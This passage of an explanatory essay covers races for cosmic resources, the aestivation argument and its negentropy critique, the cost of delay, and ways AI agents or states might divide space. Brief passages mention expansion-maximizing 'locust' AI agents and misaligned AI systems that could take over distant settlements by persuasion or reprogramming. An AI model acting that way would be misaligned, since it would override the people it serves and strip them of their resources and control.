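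Rivals can also spend only what they already have. Two groups that share one solar system and compete for the Milky Way's 250 billion stars might spend everything they own, but this would be only one part in 250 billion of the prize. Near the end of the expansion, the settlers own a great deal but have little left to compete for. When only 1% of the territory is unclaimed, even an r of 1 gives two rivals a reason to spend no more than 0.5% of the total. With two rivals and an r of 1, a single contest destroys at most a third of everything, which happens when the starting stock is half as large as the prize.

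A series of contests could destroy more. If Dai's two players then competed for nine more galaxies one at a time, and treated each contest separately, they would burn the equivalent of 5 galaxies out of 11. Ten players would burn the equivalent of 9. Dai suggested that something like this could happen if probes can travel only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, because colonies in the middle of settled space would keep finding new targets within range.

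The loss also depends on how fast anyone can use up a star. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and in that time a star like the Sun gives off only about a hundred-thousandth of its lifetime output. Settlers who captured all this light and used it for racing would still leave nearly all of the star's fuel untouched. Dai answered that they might find a way to turn a star's mass directly into energy, perhaps by feeding it to small black holes, which are expected to give off their mass as radiation. Nobody knows whether this could work on such a scale. If it can't, a race within one galaxy could use very little of the fuel in its stars.

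*Relativistic Colonization* concludes that a race across space might burn a large proportion of all reachable resources as rocket fuel. It argues that probes that stay inactive for the whole journey would lose to probes that gather matter along the way and use it to copy themselves, do research and speed up. A probe moving at nearly the speed of light has to accelerate whatever it collects by throwing other matter backwards. The faster it travels, the more matter it needs for the same amount of useful energy, and the harder the leftovers are for anyone else to use.

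A reply to the post points out that such probes gain very little from going faster. Raising the speed from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times the energy and shortens the trip by 0.9%, so a 1% detour to collect fuel would cancel the benefit. The post's author answered that probes might rarely need to stop, or might get their fuel from dust and dark matter directly ahead of them. But a typical galaxy has much more of its ordinary matter in stars than in dust, and a probe that never slows down would pass by nearly all of those stars.

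### Can patient settlers keep up?

Low waste would do little for colonists who save resources if faster, greedier rivals took everything first. Hanson's selection argument implies that this would happen, because colonists who set anything aside fall behind. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, argued in 2012 that patient colonists could avoid falling behind by racing as hard as anyone until no unclaimed galaxies were left, and only then using their resources for what they valued.

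Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill space with rich and happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand as fast as possible. A probe must already carry a large store of technical and astronomical data, so an instruction to create good lives after the race adds almost nothing to its weight. At the storage density that Armstrong and Sandberg consider possible for diamond, ten gigabytes of instructions would weigh less than a ten-trillionth of what a 30-gram replicator weighs. Shulman supposed that the extra weight might slow the Eudaimonians by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, far less than the differences that collisions or uneven distances between stars would cause.

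In an endless universe, even this penalty would eventually let the Locusts surround them. But the expansion of space limits the race to billions of light-years, so selection has little time to work. Shulman also expected values to change rarely along the way, because probes can keep several copies of their instructions and correct errors by comparing them.

In a comment, Hanson agreed that patient settlers could control much of the unburned territory if they controlled much of the original frontier. But he said they would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and start using each oasis only after it had fallen too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

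By this argument, savers could keep their share, but the race would still waste resources. While racing, the Eudaimonians would burn as much as the Locusts. Shulman gives extreme examples, such as a racer dismantling clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send advice that speeds up the frontier by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would join in early on if it increased the amount they could eventually use. They would stop as unclaimed territory ran out, because burning galaxies they wanted to use would no longer help them claim more, but the Locusts might carry on.

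Copying a rival's methods until the contest is over is an example of what AI researchers call strategy-stealing. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) discusses the idea that people could keep their share of long-term influence by having AI systems aligned with them copy whatever rival AI systems do. Dai argues in his post that this assumption relies on one side's gain being the other's loss, and that it fails when a race or a war can leave everyone worse off. A cautious side may be unable to copy a rival's willingness to risk disaster.

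In a 2025 talk, philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two dangers that people often confuse. In the first, all the racers would prefer a slower expansion but cannot agree on it. For example, an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, because it could have turned that galaxy into paperclips. Better coordination would solve this problem, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced technology would make coordination easier. In the second, some of the racers have locust values and do not want to stop. They do not mind burning galaxies for speed, so they would not prefer any slower plan.

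Restraining locusts may therefore mean preventing anyone from creating them, or limiting who may settle space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this, but he finds the necessary degree of control frightening because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He also questions whether a locust world would be worthless, since locusts would need intelligence to build spacecraft and might be conscious.

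Greenblatt considers strongly locust-like values unlikely. Selection within a galaxy is also unlikely to produce them if probes can cross it in one or two jumps, as Ord expects. In that case, someone would have to give the probes such values, deliberately or by mistake.

### Attack and defence

After the race, savers still have to protect their resources. Sandberg's calculations assume that nobody can take a claimed resource by force. He defends this assumption by arguing that if owners can turn matter into energy, they can threaten to destroy their resources before an invader gets them. An invader that wants only resources would then have no reason to come.

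Sandberg acknowledges that the threat does not work against attackers with other aims, and locusts might welcome the burning of resources. The threat also works only if the owner can burn a star before the invader stops it. The fast conversion that Dai has in mind would therefore let racers waste more but also make an owner's threat more credible. If stars can only burn slowly, a race would consume less, but an invader could still capture most of the fuel.

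A commenter replying to Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, because attackers must cross vast distances and whoever arrives first can protect a system with a small fraction of its resources unless the attacker uses far more. The commenter therefore estimates that leaving locusts completely unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. This in effect assumes that locusts ruin everything if attackers have the advantage and almost nothing if defenders do. *Against the Empire* (2008) also argues that conquest takes much more resources than settling empty sites, and adds that an arms race diverts resources from a civilization's real goals even if no war follows.

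Carlsmith is wary of confident claims that defence would win, and the comment itself mentions a serious counterargument. The most efficient way to use a star may be to surround it with huge structures that cannot dodge a projectile. One kilogram moving at a Lorentz factor of 2 carries kinetic energy equivalent to about 21 megatons of TNT. If an attacker ten light-years away launched a projectile at 99% of the speed of light, the defenders would see the launch only about five weeks before impact. Owners might have to give up the most efficient structures to be safe, which would be a loss even in peacetime.

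Some attacks would destroy resources without capturing any. Physicists have speculated that empty space could collapse into a lower-energy state. This collapse, called vacuum decay, would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The same commenter guesses, from conversations with better-informed people, that there is perhaps a 40% chance that somebody could trigger it deliberately. The 80% estimate excludes vacuum decay because it wouldn't give anyone more resources, though it would matter greatly to anyone trying to save resources.

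Distance protects settlements less against information than against physical attack. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that settlements safe from physical attack could still receive misaligned AI systems or dangerous ideologies at the speed of light. An attacker that persuaded or reprogrammed a star system's owners could take it over without sending warships.

Small risks of this kind add up over the periods a patient owner might wait. At a yearly risk of one in a million, the owner has less than a 0.01% chance of still holding its resources after 10 million years. To have an even chance after a billion years, it would have to keep the yearly risk below about one in 1.4 billion. An owner who could not keep the risk that low would do better to use the resources sooner, unless waiting multiplied their value enough to make up for the risk.

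## Whether resources would be worth more in a colder universe

The universe is cooling, and some steps in computing need less energy in colder surroundings. According to one argument from physics, an owner who waits long enough could therefore get about 10³⁰ times as much out of a resource. If the argument is right, agents racing to use up a resource today would destroy nearly all of its value. Critics reply that a careful user can compute today without losing any ability to compute later. This removes most of the reason to stay idle, but careless use could still be extremely wasteful.

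### Landauer's limit

A bit is a unit of information that is either 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so a system with two possible states ends up with one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, and the total never falls. The entropy that leaves the bit, k ln 2, therefore has to go somewhere else. (Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.) Moving an amount of entropy S into surroundings at temperature T means giving them heat of T · S, so erasing a bit takes at least

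E = k · T · ln 2.

The physicist Rolf Landauer published this limit in 1961. Today's computers use far more energy than it requires, but an advanced civilization's computers might come close to it.

The largest cold place to put waste heat is the cosmic background radiation, which is left over from the early universe and fills all of space. Its temperature is now 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and falls as space expands. If the expansion keeps accelerating, the temperature will not fall forever, because every observer will have a horizon, a distance beyond which nothing can reach them, and physicists expect the horizon to give off extremely faint radiation. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives the temperatures and dates below.

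| Background temperature | When | Bits that one joule can erase |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | today | 4 × 10²² |
| 10⁻⁸ K | in about 270 billion years | 10³¹ |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K (the floor) | in about 1.4 trillion years | 4 × 10⁵² |

### Computing without erasing

Many operations erase no information. A computer that flips a bit, for example, can flip it back. An AND gate does lose information, because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of the three other pairs of inputs.

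In 1973, Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed how to avoid this loss through reversible computing. A computer can keep every intermediate result, copy the answer, and then run all its steps backwards to return its memory to its starting state. This takes more memory and more steps, but in principle the calculation itself uses up no energy.

Even a perfect reversible computer would use some energy, because heat or a stray particle will sometimes flip a bit, and correcting the error means erasing the record of it. In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), a podcast interview, Sandberg said that error correction would probably use the most energy in the long run. Landauer's limit therefore still matters to a civilization that computes reversibly, although such a civilization can do many operations for each bit it erases.

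### The aestivation argument

To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, as some animals do. Sandberg and his co-authors suggest that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources early, lie dormant while the universe cools, and use them afterwards. By their estimate, a mass equal to the Earth's could power more computing in the far future than burning the whole observable universe could today. (With the full factor of 10³⁰, it would be about 100 times more.)

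The idea had forerunners. In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed hibernation as a way to make a limited supply of energy last longer. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, conjectured that heat would shape the policies of advanced civilizations, because computers work more efficiently in colder surroundings.

Sandberg and colleagues offered aestivation as an explanation of why nobody has seen any aliens, which requires six assumptions:

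- Some civilizations matured much earlier than ours.
- They can expand over large volumes and control what is there.
- They have solved their coordination problems.
- They can keep control of their volume against other civilizations.
- At least some of them choose to aestivate.
- Dormant civilizations are almost invisible.

The assumptions about coordination and control matter most for competing AI agents, and Sandberg and colleagues find those two the hardest to judge. If an agent sharing a pool of resources went dormant, the others would take its share before it woke. Even a civilization with no rivals would have to stop its own members from using resources early. They suggest leaving automatic systems running to guard the resources against both rivals and members.

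### How large the gain would be

A civilization's own activity keeps it warmer than the background. In the paper's example, a civilization fills a sphere 326 million light-years across, the size of a supercluster of galaxies. Using one watt would keep it at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ K, far above the floor. Its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it uses, so using a fixed supply of energy 10,000 times as fast makes it ten times as warm and cuts the number of erasures the supply allows to a tenth.

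Sandberg and colleagues work out three ways of using up the ordinary matter in such a supercluster. (The last duration in the table follows from the energy and power they give.)

| Strategy | Temperature | Power | Duration | Erasures, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish before protons decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 10⁸⁰ |
| Stop at the useful limit of cold | 10⁻⁸ K | 10¹⁰ W | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ |
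| Run as cold as possible | about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | 10¹¹⁵ |

The figure of 10⁸⁰ appears to be a mistake. All three strategies use the same energy, so the number of erasures should be inversely proportional to the temperature. The power, duration and temperature given in the paper imply about 10⁹⁰ erasures. At today's 2.7 K, the same matter would allow about 7 × 10⁸⁴.

Waiting therefore multiplies the number of erasures by about 360,000 under the fastest strategy, 270 million under the middle one and 10³⁰ under the coldest. The famous factor of 10³⁰ requires a civilization to pause for 10¹⁷ years after each erasure to shed the heat. The paper calls the middle strategy more realistic. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, further cooling no longer prevents errors, because they come mainly from quantum tunnelling, in which particles pass through barriers that should hold them. Both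 colder strategies also fail if protons, and with them ordinary matter, decay first.

A 270-million-fold gain would still be enormous, but it would arrive very slowly. Cooling increases the number of bits a joule can erase by less than one part in 10 billion a year. If an owner discounts the future faster than that, or faces a higher yearly risk of losing the stock, waiting is not worthwhile for any length of time. An owner with an even chance of surviving each billion years faces a yearly risk at least seven times too high to justify waiting. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilization would have made its risks tiny, and that its members could pause their minds so that the wait felt like an instant. Pausing might make them willing to wait, but it would not protect the stock from accidents or rivals.

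### The objection: entropy can go elsewhere

Bennett, the pioneer of reversible computing, challenged the argument with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy, which is how far a system is below its maximum entropy. Erasing one bit uses up one bit of negentropy, whatever the background temperature.

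A computer can clear a bit by swapping it with a zero from a blank memory. In principle this needs no energy, but it uses up one of the memory's blank spaces. Any system below its maximum entropy can serve the same purpose, and today's universe is full of such systems because hot stars sit next to cold planets and gas.

To find the mistake in the original argument, Bennett and colleagues built a model with four parts:

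- a memory that gradually fills with errors
- a store that can supply a lot of energy but cannot absorb entropy
- a background whose temperature falls over time
- a machine that uses energy from the store to move entropy from the memory to the background

In this model, waiting does let the same energy erase more bits. The entropy can only go into the background, so each erasure takes kT ln 2 of energy, which falls with the background temperature T. But the model depends on a very unusual energy store, since real ones can nearly always take in entropy as well.

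Suppose an owner has two blocks of metal, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, and each takes one joule to warm by one degree. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasing machine, which puts the entropy from the memory into the cooler block. The process stops when both blocks reach 250 K. Their combined entropy has then risen by

ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 0.446 joules per kelvin,

which is room for 4.7 × 10²² erased bits. The background temperature does not appear in the calculation, so the owner gains nothing by putting it off.

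Using the blocks in this way also barely reduces the number of bits they can erase later. They still hold all their energy, and an owner who later used them with the background at the temperature floor could erase about 2 × 10⁵⁵ bits. The reduction is exactly the 4.7 × 10²² bits already erased.

An owner who instead ran an engine between the blocks and the open sky today could erase about 2 × 10²⁵ bits, but would be left with two cold blocks. This gives up nearly all the blocks' potential, and Bennett and colleagues compare it to eating the seed corn. Their objection therefore allows early activity only if the owner keeps waste heat out of the background. Agents in a race would probably not do this, because ideal engines run very slowly and a rival that let its heat escape could work faster.

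### When waiting still pays

Once an owner has evened out all the temperatures within a reservoir, only the difference between the reservoir and the background is left to exploit. Suppose the reservoir takes C joules to warm by one degree, and let b be its temperature divided by the background's. As an ideal engine cools the reservoir to the background temperature T, it yields work of C · T · (b − 1 − ln b). Dividing by the cost of an erasure, kT ln 2, gives the number of bits the owner can erase:

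N = (C / (k ln 2)) · (b − 1 − ln b).

For a reservoir at 300 K with C equal to one joule per degree, the results are:

| Background temperature | b | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K | 110 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0027 K | 110,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 1.1 × 10³² | 1.2 × 10⁵⁵ |

Bennett and colleagues call an owner greedy if it runs the engine whenever there is any difference in temperature. A greedy owner erases 1.1 × 10²⁵ bits at once, which leaves the reservoir as cold as the background. The two then cool together, and the owner gets almost nothing more. If the background temperature halves and an owner waits for the whole drop before using it, the bracket in the formula equals 0.31. If the owner uses the drop in ten small steps instead, the brackets add up to 0.025, and with a hundred steps, 0.002. A patient owner leaves the reservoir untouched until the background reaches its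 floor, and then erases 10³⁰ times as many bits as the greedy owner.

Waiting is therefore worthwhile under two conditions. The owner must already have used up all the differences within the matter it can reach, and it must control all of that matter well enough to stop heat from leaking between its parts or into the background.

The need to control everything comes from another way to erase bits. An owner can use a little inert material to build an insulated box and trap some of the background radiation. The radiation outside keeps cooling, so a box filled later will be colder. An engine can run between the two boxes and put entropy into the trapped radiation instead of the open sky. Background radiation today carries only about 2 billion bits of entropy per cubic metre, so the boxes would have to be huge. But as long as matter remains to build more, the owner can keep erasing bits without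 losing any later bonus.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that the falling background temperature gives a civilization an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible, including burnt-out and inert parts that would otherwise be worthless. They consider a single civilization, but the same reason would apply to each of several rivals. In the contests for galaxies that Wei Dai described, rivals use up resources in proportion to the value of the prize, so making inert matter valuable would lead them to use up more. However, Sandberg and colleagues, who made the original argument, note that a civilization with limited wants could stay at home and wait, though it would risk meeting others that had expanded.

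Even for an owner who meets both conditions, the gain is uncertain. The model treats the background as infinitely large, but a real region of space contains a limited number of photons (particles of light). Near the floor, those photons would carry so little energy that even a photon mass far below what experiments can now detect would change the result. Bennett and colleagues also question how well any owner could insulate a reservoir for that long. Their reasoning applies equally to goals other than computing, such as pushing matter into beautiful shapes.

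### The reply, and black holes as a place for entropy

Hanson and Sandberg argued about this in *for the fermi paradox fans*, a mailing-list discussion three years before the aestivation paper. Hanson (2014) held that Landauer's limit concerns raw energy, which is never used up. Free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do useful work, does run out, but a given amount of it can erase the same number of bits over a wide range of temperatures. Sandberg (2014) accepted that a computer could swap its errors into an ordered store, but asked how anyone could reversibly put a bit into the background radiation. He suspected that preparing such stores would take more free energy now than in the far future. Hanson answered that erasing a bit reversibly means swapping it for a known one in a store of negentropy, and that the background radiation is in effect a large store of this kind.

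The 2017 paper mentions ordered stores but assumes that making one takes work unless nature provides it. Bennett and colleagues reply, in effect, that nature has already provided them. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarized his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, he said that a computer with blank memory could clear a bit without using energy, but that the memory would eventually fill up. Both sides can accept this, but they disagree about how much of the universe counts as blank memory.

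Large black holes are another place to put entropy today. In theory, a black hole's temperature falls as its mass rises, and one with the mass of a billion suns would be at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ K. A joule of heat sent into it could allow about 2 × 10³⁹ bit erasures, about 40 million billion times as many as the background allows now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the black hole will remain colder than the background for another 520 billion years. An owner near one could therefore get part of the benefit of a colder universe without waiting.

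But the heat is very hard to recover, because a black hole of this size would take about 10⁹⁴ years to radiate its energy away. Hanson expected that building huge black holes and then extracting their energy would produce the most entropy. He thought the time this takes might do more than the background temperature to limit when a civilization uses its negentropy.

Later work suggests that black holes obey Landauer's limit too. *Landauer's principle and information at the cosmological horizon* (2024) notes that few researchers have studied the limit together with gravity, and describes a 2024 proof by Cortês and Liddle that black hole radiation meets it exactly. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026), a black hole without charge or spin is never colder than the cosmic horizon, but one with nearly the maximum charge or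 spin can be. The same paper calculates that a civilization within one horizon can perform at most about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations in total, whether it puts the entropy into heat or into ordered matter.

### If dark energy is changing

The temperature floor depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, and the calculation assumes that dark energy's density never changes. Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported in September that a catalogue of exploding stars suggests dark energy changes over time. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey also do not quite fit the standard theory.

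The evidence is not settled. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) points out that the signal in a large map of galaxies came from combining it with other data, and that a 2026 result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the expansion is still speeding up. A change in dark energy would affect the case for waiting in different ways:

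- **It weakens and then levels off.** The floor falls with the square root of the density, so a quarter of today's density would halve the floor temperature and double the greatest possible gain.
- **It fades away completely.** There would be no floor, but the universe would cool much more slowly. Reaching 10⁻⁸ K would take very roughly 10²³ years instead of 270 billion. Sandberg and colleagues say that a patient civilization would then wait until matter decayed or its own heat outweighed the background.
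- **It grows without limit.** The expansion would eventually tear everything apart, so owners would have to use their resources before then. The paper expects this to be far enough away for waiting still to make sense.
- **The expansion reverses.** Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, calls such a "Big Crunch" a remote possibility. The background would warm up again as space shrank. If the universe first grew to ten times its present size, the background would reach only 0.27 K, and waiting could gain at most a factor of ten.

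None of this affects the objection by Bennett and colleagues, because entropy can go into stars, planets and blank memories however dark energy behaves. But it makes the factor of 10³⁰ even less reliable as a basis for planning.

### What disappears while an owner waits

Nature also uses resources up. Sandberg and colleagues estimate the main losses:

| Loss | Size |
|---|---|
| Starlight over a star's whole life | 0.07% of its mass |
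| Matter that collapses into black holes when heavy stars die | about 2.5% of the matter that forms stars |
| Gas that escapes from large galaxies | probably under 4% |
| Matter outside the home cluster of galaxies | nearly all, unless somebody settles or moves it |

The loss of starlight is small only for an owner that can turn much of a star's mass into energy. One possible method is to drop matter towards a rapidly spinning black hole. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sandberg said that this could release up to 40% of the matter's mass as energy, nearly 600 times what a star gives off as light. Nuclear fusion releases less than 1%, so for an owner with nothing better, the lost starlight is roughly a tenth of the available energy.

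Starlight also matters more if negentropy is the scarce resource. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) reports that, apart from the formation of black holes, the largest source of entropy in the present universe is dust that absorbs starlight and re-emits it as heat. A civilization could replace the dust with computers without taking anything from later users.

The expansion of space puts far more matter out of reach than the stars burn. Groups of galaxies will become isolated from one another in about 100 billion years, long before the background cools to 10⁻⁸ K. To keep distant matter, settlers would have to reach it early and perhaps send it home. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that settlers spreading at nearly the speed of light could bring back about 7.7% of the mass they reached, using up the rest to move it. This would still be 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster.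 They would recover about a hundredth as much if they could not use thin gas and dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most matter.

So even an owner that planned to wait a trillion years before using any matter would have a reason to claim it early. Coordination would have to prevent waste both in the race to claim resources and in their later use.

### "Astronomical Waste" and the cost of delay

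"Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument about what is lost through delay. Stars are shining on empty space, and an advanced civilization could use their energy to support vast numbers of good lives, so each year without such a civilization wastes an enormous amount of potential value. This seems to be a reason to move as fast as possible.

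Bostrom concluded instead that utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, should care far more about safety than speed. The resources will last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1% of them. A delay at least that long would be worthwhile if it reduced by one percentage point the risk that civilization never gets to use them. Speed matters more to people who care mainly about those already alive, many of whom would die during a delay.

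Yearly losses are proportionally small, which supports Bostrom's conclusion. Each year, at most about one in a billion reachable galaxies passes out of reach, and starlight carries away less than a ten-trillionth of the stars' mass. Both losses are huge in absolute terms, but neither is a good reason to accept even a small extra risk of disaster.

Sandberg and colleagues add that aestivation would strengthen the argument for safety, because the future would then be worth even more. They infer that reducing risks early and coordinating would also matter more. If unused matter keeps or gains value over time, most of what Bostrom counts as waste is the starlight and the lost galaxies, since the remaining matter can still be used later.

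### Running slowly

Hurrying can waste negentropy even if a colder background is no help. Real computers lose some to a kind of friction, and Bennett and colleagues explain that this loss is inversely proportional to the time each operation takes. Very slow operation has its own cost, since errors build up in the meantime. If an operation takes time t, its total cost is

a/t + e · t,

where a measures the friction and e the rate of errors. The cost is lowest when t equals √(a/e). A computer running ten times faster than this pays about five times as much per operation, and one running a hundred times faster pays about fifty times as much.

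Racing agents have a reason to run faster than the most economical speed, because thinking sooner than a rival can decide who wins. A race in computing alone could then waste 80% of the negentropy it used, or 98% at the higher speed. Hanson's blog post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* concludes that aliens might want to run their computers slowly but should start as soon as possible. He adds that they would have to stay fairly active to watch for attacks.

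### Keeping options open

The strongest reason to save may be that a later owner could make better choices. Suppose a civilization has two possible uses for its stock of resources. Only one has any value, and the civilization thinks each is equally likely to be that one. If it spends everything now, it can expect to get half the possible value, whether it picks one use or divides the stock between them. If it first finds out which use is valuable, it can get the full value. A race that used up the stock before then would therefore have an expected loss of half the possible value.

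This gain depends on how uncertain the civilization is and whether it would learn more. If it were already 95% sure, using the stock immediately would lose only 5%. Agents with locust values would gain nothing, because they already know what they want to do with every resource. Other agents could reflect for even a thousand years and lose very little, unless a rival used the time to take more.

In the aestivation paper, Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilization choose a plan that leaves room for other values, because it may be unsure of its ultimate values and its settlers may be unable to renegotiate after they leave. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that some people should live in quiet, modest societies while others build on a grand scale, because nobody yet knows which is better. He thinks extinction would close off the most options, but he also wants to avoid pleasant futures that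 leave too few.

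## Agreeing on shares before a race begins

In a unitized oil field, each owner has a fixed share of the whole field, so nobody gains by pumping first. AI agents, or the people and states behind them, could try to divide distant stars and galaxies in the same way before anyone sets out for them. They would need to know roughly what they were dividing, agree on the shares, and be able to detect and stop breaches.

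### Measuring what nobody has visited

Talks over oil fields often failed because each company had private evidence about its own lease. Distant galaxies are easier in this respect, since anyone can observe them through a telescope and nobody has private evidence from exploring them. The parties could still disagree about what the galaxies are worth, because that depends on future technology. For instance, the thin gas between stars might be worthless or very valuable, depending on whether anyone learns to use it.

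Drawing lots would make this uncertainty matter less. Suppose the values of galaxies vary so widely that their standard deviation equals their average, and each party receives 100 million galaxies at random. The value of a party's share would then typically be within about 0.01% of what it expected. However, scattered holdings would be harder to settle and guard than a single region.

A territorial boundary is quicker to agree on. *carving up the future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Spain and Portugal divided the Americas between them within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493. They did so without maps, while Columbus still insisted that he had reached Asia, and the people who lived there had no say. The post warns that powerful groups could divide space just as hastily while AI is advancing rapidly. It suggests first agreeing on the outcomes that almost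 everyone wants to rule out, which takes less knowledge than a full division.

### Settling shares while nobody is ahead

Oil companies in Wyoming reached agreements quickly when they negotiated before drilling, because none of them knew which lease was best. Rivals in space could likewise agree before anyone knows who would win the race. If two rivals have an even chance of claiming everything, an equal split gives each as much as racing would on average, and saves whatever they would have burned in the race. A rival with a 90% chance of winning will demand about 90%. Such a lead could develop quickly. If automated economies double in size every year, one with a four-year head start will be 16 times as large as its rival.

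The parties' goals also affect how willing they are to settle. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) argues that a country should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie. That holds for people who value each extra slice less than the last. An agent whose benefit is proportional to the amount it controls would be indifferent between the two, so its only reason to settle would be to avoid the waste of a race.

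Any rule for dividing shares encourages people to produce more of whatever the rule counts. When Texas gave each oil well the same quota, companies drilled thousands of unnecessary wells. If every person or AI agent received an equal share of space, agents that can copy themselves would have a similar incentive to do so. With ten claimants, one that made 90 copies of itself would increase its share from 10% to 91%. The LessWrong post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests counting all clones as one claimant. Counting only claimants that existed on a certain date would also work, if nobody knew the date in advance.

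### Detecting and punishing breaches

The best time to monitor launches is before industry in space grows large. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a fusion-powered probe that can stop from half the speed of light weighs about 20 kilograms. Accelerating it to that speed takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, as much as the world now uses in four hours, so the launch would be hard to hide. But a civilization that captured all the Sun's light could supply the same energy in less than a billionth of a second.

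After the launch, news of a breach travels no faster than light. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a hypothetical trade between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Andy promises to run digital copies of Earl, and Earl devotes some resources to what Andy values. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for about 2 million years before he finds out. He may never find out, because from a distance a computer running copies of Earl could look the same as one doing anything else.

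Suppose that cheating is visible, that keeping the agreement costs Andy an amount c each year, and that Earl's side of it is worth b to him each year. If Andy cheats, he saves c from then on, and loses b only after the L years that the news takes to reach Earl. If he discounts the future at a rate r, he does better by keeping the agreement only if

b · e^(−rL) > c.

If b is twice c, Andy's yearly discount rate must be below about one in 3.6 million, because Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away. If he lived ten light-years away, any rate below 7% would be low enough. The threat of ending an exchange can therefore keep the owners of neighbouring stars honest, but it works between owners of different galaxies only if they are extremely patient.

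It does not work against a one-time theft, because an agent that seizes somebody else's galaxy already has what it wanted. Forethought adds that agents in other galaxies would probably rather strengthen their own defences than spend resources on a distant war.

The parties could instead hand over a deposit in advance. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes a proposal for countries that sign environmental treaties to put large sums in escrow, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. If a country gains 10 units from a breach and can keep them, and inspectors catch half of all breaches, the deposit must be more than 20 units to deter it. A deposit could deter an illegal launch from the solar system, but it would hardly deter colonists a billion light-years away, who would have no use for a deposit held on Earth.

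### What the law says now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans national appropriation, so no country may claim the Moon, an asteroid or any other celestial body as its territory. Countries disagree about whether mining a celestial body counts as appropriation. In 2015, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens and companies own, use and sell the space resources they obtain. According to GIS Reports' *Who will own outer space?*, Luxembourg and Japan have also passed such laws, and these laws are shaping the interpretation of "appropriation".

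Under these laws, nobody owns an asteroid, but a company owns whatever it mines from one. The laws therefore apply the rule of capture to space. They make it safer to invest in mining but give companies no reason to leave anything for later.

The 1979 Moon Agreement calls for an international regime to manage space resources and share them among all countries. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* reports that only 17 countries have ratified it and that Saudi Arabia has withdrawn. American space enthusiasts and entrepreneurs campaigned against the agreement, and the leading spacefaring countries never joined.

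The United Nations is trying to get countries to agree on recommended principles. In March 2025, a working group's vice-chair issued the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated Initial draft set of recommended principles WG SRA* marks the changes that countries had made or proposed by the end of that year's session, including some that the group had not yet discussed in detail.

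That October, the working group still had no common understanding of four principles, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). A proposed addition to the principle on appropriation would state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The group had not decided whether to say the same about using resources.

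In 2026, the group agreed to circulate a consolidated draft by early September and to hold up to six meetings, starting on 24 September. It hopes to reach consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026). Consensus on these principles would be far from an agreement on who gets which share of the galaxy. Martinez and Johnson argue in *Is space a Global Common?* (2026) that countries increasingly reject the idea of space as a global commons, which makes the idea less useful as a basis for new rules.

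### Proposals for governing space after advanced AI

Forethought expects that without new rules, whichever country or company first grabs a space resource will hold it indefinitely ("seizers keepers"). Its *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests that countries could agree to read the Outer Space Treaty in a way that makes such grabs clearly illegal. It also suggests that if countries expect the treaty to break down once space resources become very valuable, they could agree in advance on a better way to allocate those resources.

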